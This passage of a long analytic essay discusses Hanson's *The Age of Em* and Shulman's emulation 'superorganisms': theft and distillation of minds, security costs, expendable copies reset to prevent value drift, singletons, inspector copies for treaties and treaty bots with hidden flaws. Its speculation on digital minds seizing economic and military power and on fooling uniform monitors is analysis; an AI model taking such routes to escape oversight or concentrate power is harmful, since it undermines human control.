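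That figure is less bold than it looks, because the bet he proposed starts only when an emulation costs as little as the median human worker, and he left the required share of income and the number of doublings unspecified, as X and D. He also relied on a contrast between tightly integrated brains and modular software, which ages quickly. That contrast fits hand-written programs better than networks trained as a whole.

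Hanson was more successful when he called it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to find a single insight and leap ahead of everyone else. Recent progress looks much more like gradual accumulation. Todd credits it to larger initial training, reinforcement learning, more computing while a model answers, and better software around AI agents, all of which kept working.

Hanson has continued to discuss the scenario. In an essay quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he wrote that AI would probably drive the next jump in growth, perhaps as emulations or perhaps "in more alien forms". In *Robin Hanson on the Age of AI and Large Language Models*, a Closer To Truth interview at MindFest 2025, he discussed language models, prediction markets and AI consciousness. Foresight Institute's *Robin Hanson* lists a 2026 talk in Puerto Rico under the full title of his book, ten years after the book came out.

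### Which conclusions carry over to trained AI

Since trained AI came first, the book is now most useful for the conclusions that don't require a human brain.

| Conclusion | What it requires | Does it hold for trained AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs little more than hardware where entry is easy | Copying | Yes |
| Talent earns almost no premium | Copying | Yes, where rivals offer similar skill |
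| The workforce grows as fast as factories can make computers | Copying | Yes |
| Workers need breaks, friends and familiar teams | Human psychology | Only if training produces similar needs |
| Clan members trust one another and protect a shared name | Human psychology | Uncertain |
| Workers crowd into a few cities | Human conversation at very high speed | Mostly no |
| The same few hundred minds lead for a whole era | Minds that nobody can redesign | No |
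| Skills stay inside separate persons who cannot merge | Minds that nobody can redesign | No |

The first group applies to any AI that can do the whole job. For the second group, someone would have to test how a particular AI behaves, because its copies have no childhood or family feeling that would help predict their behavior. The third group fails almost by definition, because developers can retrain a model, add a skill to it and replace every copy with the new version.

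Most of Hanson's reasons for expecting many competitors are in the second and third groups. Workers have friends and teams outside their clan, employers guard against clan favouritism, and no clan can absorb another's talents. Applying the book to trained AI therefore removes most of its reasons to expect competition rather than consolidation, while leaving its prediction of low wages in place. Hanson's argument that innovation comes in many small steps spread over many teams still applies, but it concerns the companies that build the minds, and it holds only as long as none of them can keep enough of those steps to itself.

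## Theft of minds and the cost of security

A developer that improves a mind can keep the improvement to itself only as long as nobody steals the file. Unlike stealing a lorry, copying a mind leaves the original in place, so the owner may never find out. The thief can run as many copies as he has computers for, and the owner can't really get the file back because the thief can always keep another copy.

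Stealing a copy of an emulation also means kidnapping a person. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who stole one copy of an upload might make millions more and torture them into slave labour in secret. Torturing a mind inside a computer leaves no direct physical evidence. He thought uploads might prefer physical bodies with "skulls" that would self-destruct if anyone broke in, and that without strong cryptography they might be wary of travelling over a network.

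In *The Age of Em*, some emulations let anyone copy and run them, but Hanson expects most to fear theft, because it could expose their secrets and make them lose their investments. A kidnapper could question a copy, restart it from the same saved state when one approach failed, and try another until it talked. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) add that experiments on exact copies could reveal psychological weaknesses shared by the whole clan, so one theft could endanger every member.

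### What the thief gains

In the wage formula from the 1994 scenario, an employer pays for hardware (h), a share of the training cost (T divided by N copies working H hours each) and an extra payoff (p). A thief who makes a stolen copy work pays for the hardware but keeps the rest. He also has to hide the computer and control the worker, which costs him s an hour:

thief's gain per hour = T / (N × H) + p − s.

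If we ignore p, training in the earlier invented example adds $20 an hour to the wage in a trade with 10 copies and 2 cents in a trade with 10,000. If hiding and controlling a stolen copy costs 20 cents an hour, the thief gains $19.80 an hour in the small trade and loses 18 cents an hour in the large one. Rare skills are therefore the better target, although the thief can't sell much of them before the price falls.

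Hanson's warning that a high minimum wage would tempt people to enslave emulations rests on the same reasoning. In his example on Overcoming Bias, an emulation costs $10 a year to run and the market wage is $100, so each hidden slave yields a profit of $90 a year. Low wages would remove most of that profit. A commenter on *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson's summary written during his dispute with Caplan, gives an extreme case in which workers earn only 0.1 percent more than they cost to run, so a guard who costs 0.1 percent of that running cost uses up the whole profit.

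Hanson forecasts wages of up to about four times running costs. At the top of that range, a stolen mind that cost $10 a year to run would earn $40, leaving the thief $30 before he paid to hide anything. Wages that low would make theft much less tempting, but a careful thief could still make money.

Forced workers may also do poor work, as Hanson argued against Caplan. In *The Future of Slavery*, he adds that slaves in complex jobs more often kept some discretion and income, because motivation matters in those jobs and sabotage is easy. But he concedes that if slavery were legal, one enslaved mind could supply enough copies to fill a whole sector. A thief is also less able than a legal owner to give workers discretion, because a worker with any freedom might report him.

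A thief might do better to deceive the stolen worker. He could start a copy from a state saved on an ordinary morning, in an imitation of her usual office, with a plausible pile of work. Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional tests in simulations they can't tell from reality, which would make them especially loyal in odd situations. A stolen copy who noticed something strange might assume that her employer was testing her, and work harder. The deception would be difficult in jobs with many colleagues, since each convincing colleague would have to be another running mind.

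So far the thief has paid for his own computers. If he can also steal computing time, he saves h too. With hardware at $2 an hour, his gain from the common worker rises from 2 cents to $2.02 an hour before hiding costs, so her low wage no longer protects her from theft. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their property rights over computing time, but thought it would be more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time were easy to steal. One reason, given by Bostrom and Shulman, is that an attacker who replaces a digital population and leaves its hardware intact acquires the country's production, whereas massacring a human population destroys it.

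### Who would still pay for training

Widespread theft would also harm people who had never lost a copy. Pirates can sell a stolen skill at any price above h + s. If the owner keeps the whole trade by matching that price, she earns s an hour above her hardware cost, so she recovers the training money only if

s × N × H ≥ T.

At 20 cents an hour, each copy brings in $1,000 over its 5,000 hours, so the owner needs 1,000 copies to recover the $1 million spent on training. In the trade with 10 copies, she would recover only $10,000, so nobody would pay for the training. In the trade with 10,000 copies, honest clans already charge $2.02, less than the pirates' $2.20. Theft would therefore leave mass occupations mostly intact but wipe out narrow specialties, unless their owners could make stolen copies more expensive to use.

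Reliable records of copying history would help against theft, and Hanson expects emulations to want them and to be able to verify who they are dealing with. If a customer asked for the record, the thief would have to forge one or accept a lower price. The commenter on *The Future of Slavery* thinks even a slight preference among buyers for free labour could be decisive, because the difference in cost is so small.

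Another risk is that workers will sell copies of themselves. A copy in the mass trade earns about $10,100 in 5,000 hours, but a rival who wanted to enter the trade might pay her nearly $1 million for a copy of herself, because training a mind from scratch would cost that much. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might have to limit an individual AI's right to sell the skills it carries, or nobody would invest in training. Under such a law, an emulation could not freely decide to be copied. A clan whose members shared the same aims would need the law less.

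Stolen skills also go out of date. If the economy doubled every month, a thief would soon have to retrain his copies or steal newer ones. An owner who constantly improved her workers would lose less from each theft than one who relied on a single good mind without improving it.

A trained AI can lose value even if no one steals its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that store its skills. A thief who takes the weights has the complete model, but a rival without them can ask the model many questions and train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An imitation can take some of the original's customers without matching it in every respect.

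Guarding the weights doesn't prevent imitation, because a company can't sell a model's answers without showing them to customers. The company can block suspicious accounts, or it can keep its best model for its own use and sell only the finished products. Keeping the model in-house protects the training investment better and also gives the company a reason to enter its customers' industries instead of supplying them.

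### Hosts, travel and liability

Whoever runs an emulation's computer can copy, alter or erase her without her knowledge. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey about preserving people for later revival, notes that this may worry people more if they believe the emulation would really be them. Sandberg, quoted in Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), proposes that emulations own their hardware or have legal protection for it, since it is in a sense their body. He also mentions tamper-resistant machines and encrypted simulation.

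Owning the computer it runs on would suit a long-lived emulation, but a copy that lasts two hours can't buy one. Its clan could buy one and lend it to each copy in turn. Clans that distrusted outside hosts would therefore own a lot of hardware, and a small clan that couldn't afford its own would have to trust someone else's.

If clans distrusted networks, their members would have to travel by having their computers carried, which is slow. Carrying a computer 15 km across a city at 50 km an hour takes 18 minutes, which colleagues running at a thousand times human speed would experience as twelve and a half days. The traveller could be switched off for the journey, but her colleagues would still have to wait. At five times human speed the wait would be only an hour and a half, so clans with slower members could more easily avoid networks.

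Backups increase the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one copy. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save a copy at least every five subjective minutes, or at least 144 in a 12-hour working day. Suppose each storage site has a 1 percent chance per year of burning down and a 1 percent chance of a theft, all independent. With copies at five sites, the yearly chance of losing them all is one in ten billion, but the chance that somebody steals at least one is 4.9 percent. An owner can reduce the theft risk for a stored mind by using cryptography to split the file into five parts, so that any three restore it and two reveal nothing. The yearly chance of losing the mind and the chance of having it stolen are then each about one in 100,000. A running mind is harder to protect, because an ordinary computer has to hold it in usable form.

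Theft also complicates the rule that a clan is liable for what its members do. In a footnote to the 1994 essay, Hanson suggested using fines as punishment where possible and letting families of copies insure against them. But a thief might use stolen copies to commit fraud, and the victims would seek compensation from the clan he had robbed. If the law excused clans for stolen copies, any clan could claim that a guilty member had been stolen. Courts would need trustworthy copying records, and insurers would probably refuse to cover clans that didn't keep them.

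Insurers could cope with occasional thefts, as they do with house fires, because few would happen at the same time. A flaw in software that every host used would be much harder to insure against, since it could expose all of them at once. Bostrom and Shulman think cyberattacks may tend to hit many targets at once, and that much of the expected damage may come from rare disasters.

### A few guarded hosts or many independent ones

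Security has large fixed costs. If a host needs a $10 million security team, the team costs $10,000 per mind at a host with 1,000 minds and $10 per mind at a host with a million. Emulations would therefore save money by moving to the big host, and a large clan that guarded its own members would have the same advantage over a smaller one. But the big host would be a thousand times more valuable to rob, so its team would face better attackers.

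Bostrom and Shulman make a political case for consolidation. They argue that society must be able to govern any hardware capable of running digital minds, including private computers, because those minds could be imprisoned, copied or murdered invisibly. Like the auditor's copy in *The Age of Em*, a digital inspector could report any crime and keep no memory of the visit. If its source code were public, anyone could check how it worked. These safeguards would answer much of the privacy objection. But the inspectors would have access to every mind within their jurisdiction, so anyone who corrupted them could steal the entire population. Hidden computers anywhere outside the system would also still give thieves a refuge, which is an argument for extending the system to the whole world.

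Chomanski distrusts any single protector. He argues that officials are as selfish and ignorant as the people they regulate, and he cites studies in which child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. He would rather let emulations buy security from competing agencies, or choose their citizenship and pay taxes to whichever state treated them best. An agency would have a reason to look for badly treated emulations, because each would be a potential customer. It might find secret laboratories by their energy use.

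Chomanski's proposal works better for free emulations than for stolen ones. A captive has no income and can't change agencies, so her clan would have to pay for the search. He also proposes, for emulated animals, letting outsiders sue on behalf of a mistreated emulation and keep part of the damages. This may suit a captive better, because it would reward anyone who found her. He admits that these outsiders would profit from abuse, and suggests that liability insurers might keep them honest.

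Even a free emulation would find it hard to leave a host for good, because she couldn't be sure that the old host had deleted its copy. Competition between hosts would keep prices down without giving her back control of her file. Encrypted simulation would solve this problem if it became cheap enough, because the host would never hold a usable copy.

The choice therefore depends largely on how well ordinary owners can secure their computers. Eckersley and Sandberg similarly think that open methods and free software would make emulation safer if computers can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favour openness, which would also let many more people start emulations. Poor security would favour owners who can afford guards, though even they would be exposed to a flaw in the software they share.

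A large clan could own all its hardware and spread it over many countries. No single theft or local disaster would then destroy it, and its members would never depend on a stranger's computer. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a group of selfless agents with the same goals, spread over several jurisdictions, may withstand the actions of any one state. A government that wanted to restrain such a clan would need help from other governments.

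## Shulman's superorganisms and Hanson's reply

A clan spread over many countries could resist any one government only if its members kept acting together. Hanson's clans share a reputation and legal liability, but their members still have their own property, jobs and friends. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour much closer groups. He was then a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His *superorganisms* are groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, as worker ants do for their colony. He expected such groups to make up most of the emulation population in an unregulated market, and thought they might make it easier to form a singleton.

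### What expendable copies make possible

A person's output varies a lot with fatigue, distraction and boredom, and it stops during sleep. Shulman's superorganism regularly saves its workers' states, finds the state in which a worker performed best, and starts a copy from it whenever a short job comes in. When the copy finishes, the superorganism deletes her and gives the hardware to a fresh one. If the job needs background knowledge, one copy studies the material first, and the superorganism then saves her state and uses it for each part of the job. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour.

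In an invented example, an emulation works eight hours in every 24 and averages 70 percent of her best output while working, so an hour of hardware yields only 23 percent of what she could produce in an hour at her best. Fresh copies that each run for an hour, with the first ten minutes spent on briefing, yield 83 percent, or about 3.6 times as much. Most of this gain comes from skipping rest, which the short-lived copies in *The Age of Em* also do, and Hanson estimates that those copies cut costs by a factor of two or three. Hourly replacement yields only about 19 percent more than using copies who work a full eight-hour shift and then end.

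Gains from training could be larger because they accumulate. A superorganism could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them all, use the best as the template for the next round, and delete the rest. It could run similar trials on software changes that imitate drugs, surgery or genetic differences. Most such changes would leave a mind impaired or ill, so the method works only if the group can discard its failures. Shulman adds that some improvements may work only on the mind in which researchers found them, which would increase that lineage's lead. If training results had a standard deviation of 2 percent, the best of 1,000 copies would be about 6.5 percent better than the average. Ten rounds would nearly double output if each gain carried over in full, but part of each winner's margin would be luck and would be lost.

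Copies of one saved state also start with the same motives, so the group can put some of them through psychological tests and staged situations, or observe their software directly, and apply what it learns to the rest. The copies' aims would normally diverge as they had different experiences. To prevent this *value drift*, each copy works for a limited time before the group replaces it with a fresh copy of the tested state.

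Members with common aims can also keep an agreement that nobody enforces. In the earlier example of contract law, a single clan does best with 275,000 lawyers earning $32.50 each. One more copy would earn $27.50 above her $5 minimum and lower everyone's wage by a hundredth of a cent. A lawyer who cares only about her own branch of the clan will therefore make the extra copy. But the lost wages of all 275,000 lawyers also add up to $27.50, so a lawyer who cares about the whole group gains nothing by making it. Shulman thought superorganisms could limit their numbers in this way and spend the profits on more experiments, without relying on patents or copyright.

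### Why a copy would accept deletion

Shulman's argument requires copies to accept deletion, but their reasons can vary. Some might accept it because of their view of personal identity. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that psychological connection, rather than identity, is what matters in survival. The connection can be direct, as through memories, or run through an overlapping chain of such links, with the right kind of cause or perhaps any cause. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer towards the view that she dies.

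Deletion is a harder case, as Shulman partly recognises. The traveller's copy remembers everything up to the journey, but a worker deleted at five o'clock leaves only copies that branched off before her shift, and none of them continues from her last moments. If she branched off an hour earlier, her loss resembles the forgotten party in Hanson's 1994 essay. After a year of separate work, it would be much more like an ordinary death. This view of identity therefore supports frequent resets better than long careers that end in deletion.

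Devotion to a cause doesn't depend on any theory of personal identity. Shulman thinks a soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, might give up her place to an emulation that would do more good.

Such attitudes needn't be common, because developers could look for productive people who already have them and strengthen those attitudes through training. Even an emulation who cared only about her own future selves would want loyal copies. If she is about to split into two copies and cares equally about both, she has a reason to change her attitudes beforehand so that each copy will care as much about the other as about itself. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a set of notes on clans of human clones, also predicts selection against individualism, because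 patient and loyal clans would stick together and invest in their next generation.

However, copies with identical values can still have different aims. If a mind wants above all to stay alive, each of its copies will want to save itself. A reader commenting under *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson's 2011 reply on Overcoming Bias, points out that emulations who all put the individual first would get little advantage from sharing that value. Bostrom and Shulman therefore refer to AIs with non-indexical goals, which don't depend on who holds them. For example, all copies of a mind that wants to end malaria share that aim.

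On Econlib (2016), Caplan thought threats of pain could make willing workers unnecessary. Owners might get rested workers and better training through such threats. But they couldn't safely arm those workers or trust them with secrets, and any power the group gained would belong to the owner.

### Outbidding the self-interested

Near subsistence, a small difference in productivity can determine which emulations survive. Suppose hardware costs $2 an hour and an ordinary emulation produces $2 worth of work in that time. If a superorganism's worker produces 5 percent more, the group can bid the price of hardware up to $2.10, which the ordinary emulation can't afford. Shulman concluded that superorganisms "of one sort or another" could easily come to dominate an unregulated market.

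The argument applies to emulations who live on their wages. One whose wages fall ten cents an hour short of the cost of hardware needs another $876 a year to run continuously, which savings of $17,520 would provide at 5 percent interest. Self-interested emulations with some capital could therefore survive as a minority. Others could survive in narrow specialties where wages stay above the cost of hardware.

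A government could ban superorganisms, but Shulman thought a ban might be hard to enforce without emulated police, who might have to be a superorganism themselves to keep their values stable. A ban could also greatly reduce a country's output. If economies doubled in weeks, a country that allowed superorganisms might soon hold most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might then drop their bans, or the leading country might impose its values on them, perhaps by force.

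### War and police

Shulman also thought a country of superorganisms would be more willing to risk enormous casualties. In his example, two powers have weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other, but retaliation will kill 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants. Each inhabitant therefore faces a 90 percent chance of death, which should deter them if they are self-interested. Members of a superorganism would see the loss as no worse than everyday deletion, and the survivors could replace the dead as they used the spoils to build new hardware.

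The example leaves out several drawbacks of war. Growing back from a tenth of the original population takes 3.3 doublings, which is a little over three months if the population doubles monthly but five years if it doubles every 18 months. The spoils may be small, because a strike that destroys a country of emulations probably destroys its computers too. A third power of similar size, if one existed, could attack the winner before the winner recovered. Hanson expects emulations to fear war's destruction even if they needn't fear death.

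Backups would also make the two sides more alike. A self-interested emulation with a safe backup risks losing her recent memories rather than her life, as long as somebody will pay to restart her. Bostrom and Shulman later claimed more cautiously that some superorganisms may have a military advantage, depending on their motives and on whether the group can recover. They also noted that threats of personal punishment wouldn't deter members who are ready to die, so states might have to threaten the group's goals or its creators.

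At home, a government could staff its police, army and civil service with billions of copies of one mind, all started from the same tested state, and replace them before their loyalties changed. Shulman imagined as many as one such copy for every other resident. The copies could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

With one officer per resident, all running at the same speed as everyone else, the police would use half the country's computing power. A country with serious rivals could hardly spare that much, though a singleton might. Watching each resident 1 percent of the time would take about a hundredth as much. In a uniform force, a trick that fooled one officer would also fool the rest, and it would keep working after every reset until somebody changed the saved state.

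### Treaties between superorganisms

Superorganisms could also form a singleton by agreement. Two states that distrust each other may both want to ban a dangerous technology, but neither will want the other's inspectors searching its computers. Shulman proposed joint teams of copies from each side's lineage. The copies would run inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering, and all of them could check the incoming sensory feeds. The teams would watch and test every citizen for treaty violations.

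Each inspector would have an independent way to alert the outside world. Messages would be public, and short enough to prevent hidden codes. Regular resets to a saved state would erase any military secrets the inspectors had learned, so a country could admit them without helping its enemies. Shulman thought many superorganisms could join such an arrangement until it covered the whole world.

The resets would make some violations harder to detect. An inspector who remembers nothing from last month can't notice that a laboratory has grown since then. The team would need written records, and more detailed records would be more useful to a spy.

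Bostrom and Shulman discuss a related device, a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces an agreement. If two parties build one together, the less skilled party might miss a flaw the other has hidden in it. The less skilled party could instead design the bot and let the other inspect it, but this fails if the designer can't make a capable enough bot. A government can avoid some of these problems with its own enforcement bots if it trusts everyone who builds them. The parties must also agree on the treaty's terms, and Bostrom and Shulman are less sure how much AI would help with that than with enforcement.

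Shulman thought superorganisms would have strong reasons to agree to a treaty. Without one, competition could force each of them to adopt changes that raised output but might cause insanity or alter its values. In space, competing settlers might end up using almost everything they found to settle faster, which Hanson had earlier called burning the cosmic commons. A singleton could prevent both, but it could also enforce bad values permanently. Shulman advised selecting, testing and educating the first emulations for benevolence, so that the superorganisms they founded would keep more human values.

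### What Hanson disputes

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson took Shulman to be arguing that emulations would quickly lead to one or a few powerful superorganisms. He suspected that Shulman thought of values as a small file that a group could store unchanged in all its members. Hanson doubted that values can be separated so easily from the rest of a mind. As parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take considerable resources. He pointed out that evolution and business have achieved strong value sharing mostly on a small scale, with brains more unified than families or species, and firms more unified than nations.

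Hanson's examples mostly involve minds that developed separately. A superorganism can test one saved state and use the result for every copy, so the cost of testing, like the cost of training, is spread over the work the copies do:

cost of shared values per hour = V / W,

where V is the cost of testing one saved state and W the total hours that its copies work. If testing costs $1 million, it adds 2 cents an hour over 50 million hours of work and $20 an hour over 50,000. A larger workforce makes testing cheaper per hour, and a more varied workforce makes it more expensive.

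Hanson's point about specialisation is therefore his best objection. Copies that have adapted to different tasks can't easily merge into one mind with all their skills, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. If a mind trained in both law and engineering reaches 80 percent of a specialist's output in each, a group that uses only that mind loses a fifth of its possible output, which more than cancels the 19 percent gained from hourly replacement. The group could keep a separate template for each trade, but it would then need a thousand sets of tests for a thousand trades.

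Hanson also expected a single version to innovate much less. When a thousand copies work for a day and end, the group keeps only what they recorded. The same is true of the short-lived copies in *The Age of Em*, so the objection partly applies to his own scenario. A superorganism could let a promising copy continue and use her as the next template, but the experience that improved her skills might also change her aims. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting earlier saved states observe the effects of mental changes and then approve or veto them. That would slow value drift, but it might also block improvements that only an experienced copy can appreciate.

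Hanson doubted that people could be made more loyal without a tradeoff. Genetic and cultural evolution have long adapted human minds to loyal teams, so pushing loyalty further would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. But evolution shaped people for whom death was final. A lineage of copies may lose only an hour's memories when one member dies, so a much higher degree of loyalty might be worthwhile. Hanson's stronger point is that even copies with perfectly matched values can coordinate poorly. Two copies can still waste a day doing the same job if neither knows what the other is doing.

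### Contracts agreed before copying

Hanson thought property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of Shulman's gains more easily. Farmers, for example, have long faced starvation if their land didn't yield enough, and they lost out to others who used resources better. Before making a copy, an emulation could also agree to the terms of the copy's life. The copy would start with certain resources, and its life would end when it could no longer pay to continue. This would favour people who accept such terms peacefully, but Hanson thought it would take much less selection than devotion to a superorganism would. Every clan would need property rights anyway to protect its members from theft and enslavement by other clans, so applying them among its own members would take little extra effort.

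How well a contract would work depends on the gain in question.

| Gain | Would a contract be enough? |
|---|---|
| Restarting workers at their best | Yes, if the owner of the hardware can end the copy |
| Training by mass trial and selection | Yes, on the same condition |
| Limiting copies to keep the price up | Only if a court will enforce the limit |
| Keeping a skill from pirates | Partly, since a copy may profit from selling herself |
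| Police and soldiers who never change sides | No, because courts depend on them to enforce contracts |
| Treaties between rival states | No, unless a higher authority enforces them |

Hanson is therefore right about most of the gains within a well-governed country. The other gains depend on people keeping agreements that nobody can enforce. Shulman's examples include political action and protection against piracy. A contract may also fail if a copy changes her mind near the end of her life. Courts can't threaten her with much if she has no future, although they can still fine her clan.

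In a note at the end of *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson conceded that labour markets for emulations would have some efficient scale of training, at which all the workers in a range of tasks are copies of one intensely trained emulation. He thought these workers would agree on values more easily and so could coordinate a little better, but he saw no reason for this to lead to much more coordination on larger scales.

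### Outcompeting, growing and absorbing

Shulman's market argument supports only the claim that superorganisms would outcompete individuals. They could do that without growing very large, and even very large ones could coexist without one absorbing the rest. For example, a thousand rival superorganisms could drive out self-interested workers, and the world would still be multipolar. Hanson's concession brings him fairly close to accepting that superorganisms would outcompete individuals, since a workforce of short-lived copies of one mind would already have most of the productivity gains.

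Hanson argued that even if the benefits of sharing values outweighed the drawbacks, value-sharing groups would become only somewhat larger than today's. That depends on how far the benefits increase with size. In the earlier training example, the best of a million copies would be about 9.7 percent better than average, compared with 6.5 percent for the best of a thousand. Training a million copies instead of a thousand therefore makes workers about 3 percent more productive, which saves about 6 cents on each hour of work that costs $2. If each trainee used 5,000 hours of hardware, the larger trial would cost about $10 billion and pay for itself after some 170 billion hours of work, or one 5,000-hour career for each of about 33 million copies. Some clans in *The Age of Em* are much bigger than that, so superorganisms could grow enormous in the most common occupations, but they would have little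 reason to run such trials in specialised trades.

One superorganism would find it harder to absorb the rest through trade. Since nobody can merge two emulated minds, it could only replace the other groups' workers with its own. If one group has the best lawyers and another has the best engineers, each can outbid the other for hardware to run workers in its own field. One group would have to become the best at almost everything before it could take over the whole economy through the market. This protection is weaker for trained AI, because developers can retrain it.

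A treaty, however, could create a singleton without one group absorbing the others. Its members could keep their separate aims, so Hanson's evidence that shared values work best on a small scale doesn't rule this out. Bostrom and Shulman point out that better coordination at a lower level can also prevent coordination at a higher one, for example when firms form a cartel and block the laws that would restrain it. A strong government could suppress such a cartel, but an authority that could break up any superorganism anywhere would itself be a singleton.

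## Cities run by auctions and decision markets

Rival clans and superorganisms would still have to live side by side in a few crowded cities, and someone would have to decide who gets which space. A ruler with that power could give the best sites to copies of himself. To leave the ruler as little discretion as possible, Hanson proposes allocating space by auction and choosing policies by betting on their results.

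### Neighbours in a computing city

In *Em City By Combo Auction*, Hanson imagines the centre of an emulation city as a three-dimensional stack of computers, with power lines, cooling pipes, supports and passages for replacing parts between them. Almost every tenant's costs would depend on the neighbours. A hot computer warms the coolant that the next one needs, a pump shakes the machines beside it, and hardware stacked higher adds weight to whatever is below. A leak or an explosion may destroy the hardware next door, and a backup gives little protection if the same accident can reach it. Tenants also want to be near the people they deal with, because fast minds can't talk naturally if signals take too long to travel between them.

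The city could provide some protection itself. According to *Infrastructure*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, it might control temperature, humidity, dust and vibration as a public utility, with domes over whole districts. Conditions inside the domes might be toxic to humans.

Today one owner plans a large data centre and fills it mostly with uniform parts. Hanson doubts that anyone could plan a whole city of different organisations that way. But tenants who bought sites first and bargained afterwards would also have trouble, because 20 tenants who all affected one another might need 190 separate agreements, one for each pair.

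### Bidding for a place and its neighbours

In a *combinatorial auction*, a bidder can make one bid for a bundle of items and conditions, and wins all of it or none. Hanson's *Office By Combo Auction* starts with a firm moving to a new building, where each worker bids for a combination such as a window, a closed room and a short walk to certain colleagues. *City By Combo Auction* applies the idea to today's cities. Hanson argues that political machines once coordinated whole cities but had too much unchecked power, while local zoning boards often serve their own districts and fail to coordinate.

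In an emulation city, a tenant could bid for a space by specifying its shape, its distance from particular other tenants, and the power and cooling the tenant needs and the most it will pay for them. The tenant could also state how much vibration, leakage and explosion risk it will accept, and promise to limit what it causes. Each promise would run for a stated time and carry a penalty. Suppliers of power or cooling would also bid, naming a price for using a certain space to serve certain places. A computer would then search for the compatible set of bids with the highest total value. The revenue could pay the utilities' fixed costs and repay the city's investors.

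Suppose three bidders want two adjoining sites and would pay these monthly rents:

| Bidder | Site 1 only | Site 2 only | Both sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law clan | $10,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Chip tester | $60,000 | – | – |
| Archive | – | $25,000 | – |

The law clan needs both sites because its teams have to work next to each other. If the city sells the sites separately, the clan might bid $50,000 for each. It would then lose site 1 to the chip tester and pay $50,000 for site 2, which is worth only $10,000 on its own. Palacios-Huerta, Parkes and Steinberg (2022) call this danger "exposure risk" in *Combinatorial Auctions in Practice*. A cautious clan would bid $10,000 for each site, and the other two bidders would win the sites, which are worth a combined $85,000 to them. In a combinatorial auction the clan can safely bid $100,000 for the pair, so the sites go to the tenant who values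 them most.

Always selling the sites as a pair would not work as well. Suppose the archive would pay $50,000 if the chip tester limited its vibration, and the tester would accept the limit for $5,000 off its rent. Together they would pay $105,000 and should win. But if everyone pays what they bid, the two may still lose, because each hopes the other will raise its offer enough to beat the clan. A large clan that wants a whole district doesn't have this problem.

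Land can sell for much more as a bundle than in separate lots. Palacios-Huerta and colleagues describe a 1922 auction of 70 house sites in Alameda, California, where the winning bids for separate sites totaled $164,243.50. After an appeal, the seller accepted $350,000 for the whole property.

### Finding the winners

A city with n sites has 2^n − 1 possible bundles, which comes to three for two sites, 1,023 for ten, and about 4 × 10^37 for 125. If bidders can bid on any bundle, finding the best set of bids to accept is *NP-hard*. In the worst case, the steps required by every known method grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

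The worst case need not occur in practice. *Solids* (Goossens, Onderstal and Spieksma, 2012) describes a May 2011 auction of space in a new Amsterdam building, in which more than 100 bidders competed for 125 lots on seven floors. The winning bids together had to respect limits on ventilation, heavy-duty gas and electricity connections, and the number of people who could escape from each wing. Bidders could bid only on bundles of adjoining lots on one floor with enough light, doors and access to a utility shaft, which left only about 1,000 possible bundles. In tests with 2,000 simulated bidders, a desktop computer found the best allocation in 100 seconds on average and 452 seconds at most. According to a later paper, *Solids* (2014), restaurants, boutiques, a dentist and residents all got space.

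A city would be much harder. The average solving time roughly quadrupled when the number of bidders doubled from 1,000 to 2,000. If that continued, a million bidders would take the same computer about ten months. The Amsterdam bidders could not make bids that depended on who their neighbours were. Allowing such bids would add to the difficulty, since a million bidders form 500 billion pairs. But an emulation city would have far more computing power, and could settle for a good allocation that was not quite the best.

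Hanson also suggests letting companies compete to find the best allocation. This is sensible because it is easy to tell which of two proposed allocations is worth more, even when finding them is hard. But every company would have to see the secret bids, and Hanson grants that leaked bids and biased rules could still allow corruption.

Combinatorial auctions have had mixed results elsewhere. Palacios-Huerta and colleagues report that these auctions have raised more than $50 billion from radio spectrum, and Chile's government credits them with saving $40 million a year on school meals. They did less well in road haulage, where carriers struggled to put together good bundles and shippers rarely accepted them. Hanson's long list of conditions would make bids even harder to write, although a clan could reuse one bid for many similar teams.

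A new city can auction everything at once, but a growing city already has tenants. Hanson would let bidders ask for an option to keep their space at the same price, and name the compensation they want if the city revokes that option. In *Yay Stability Rents*, he notes that auctions with many sellers work worse, because each seller can demand far more than the property is worth to him. He likes a remedy from Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, in which every owner declares a price at which anyone may buy the property and pays a regular fee proportional to that price. They estimate that the best fee is roughly half the rate at which such property changes hands, or about 2.5 percent a year for many assets. If a tenth of an emulation city's sites changed hands every month, the same rule would set the fee at 5 percent a month. A tenant who declared a price of $1 million to avoid moving would pay $50,000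 a month, so only rich clans could count on keeping their sites.

### How futarchy makes a decision

Somebody would still have to write the auction's rules, and Hanson suggests using futarchy, or government by decision market. He first posted the idea in April 1996, as he recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026). It works as follows:

1. Voters or owners choose a measure of success.
2. Traders bet on that measure in a separate market for each option.
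3. On a set date, the government takes the option with the highest price.
4. It cancels all trades in the other markets and returns the money.
5. When the result comes in, the remaining market pays out accordingly.

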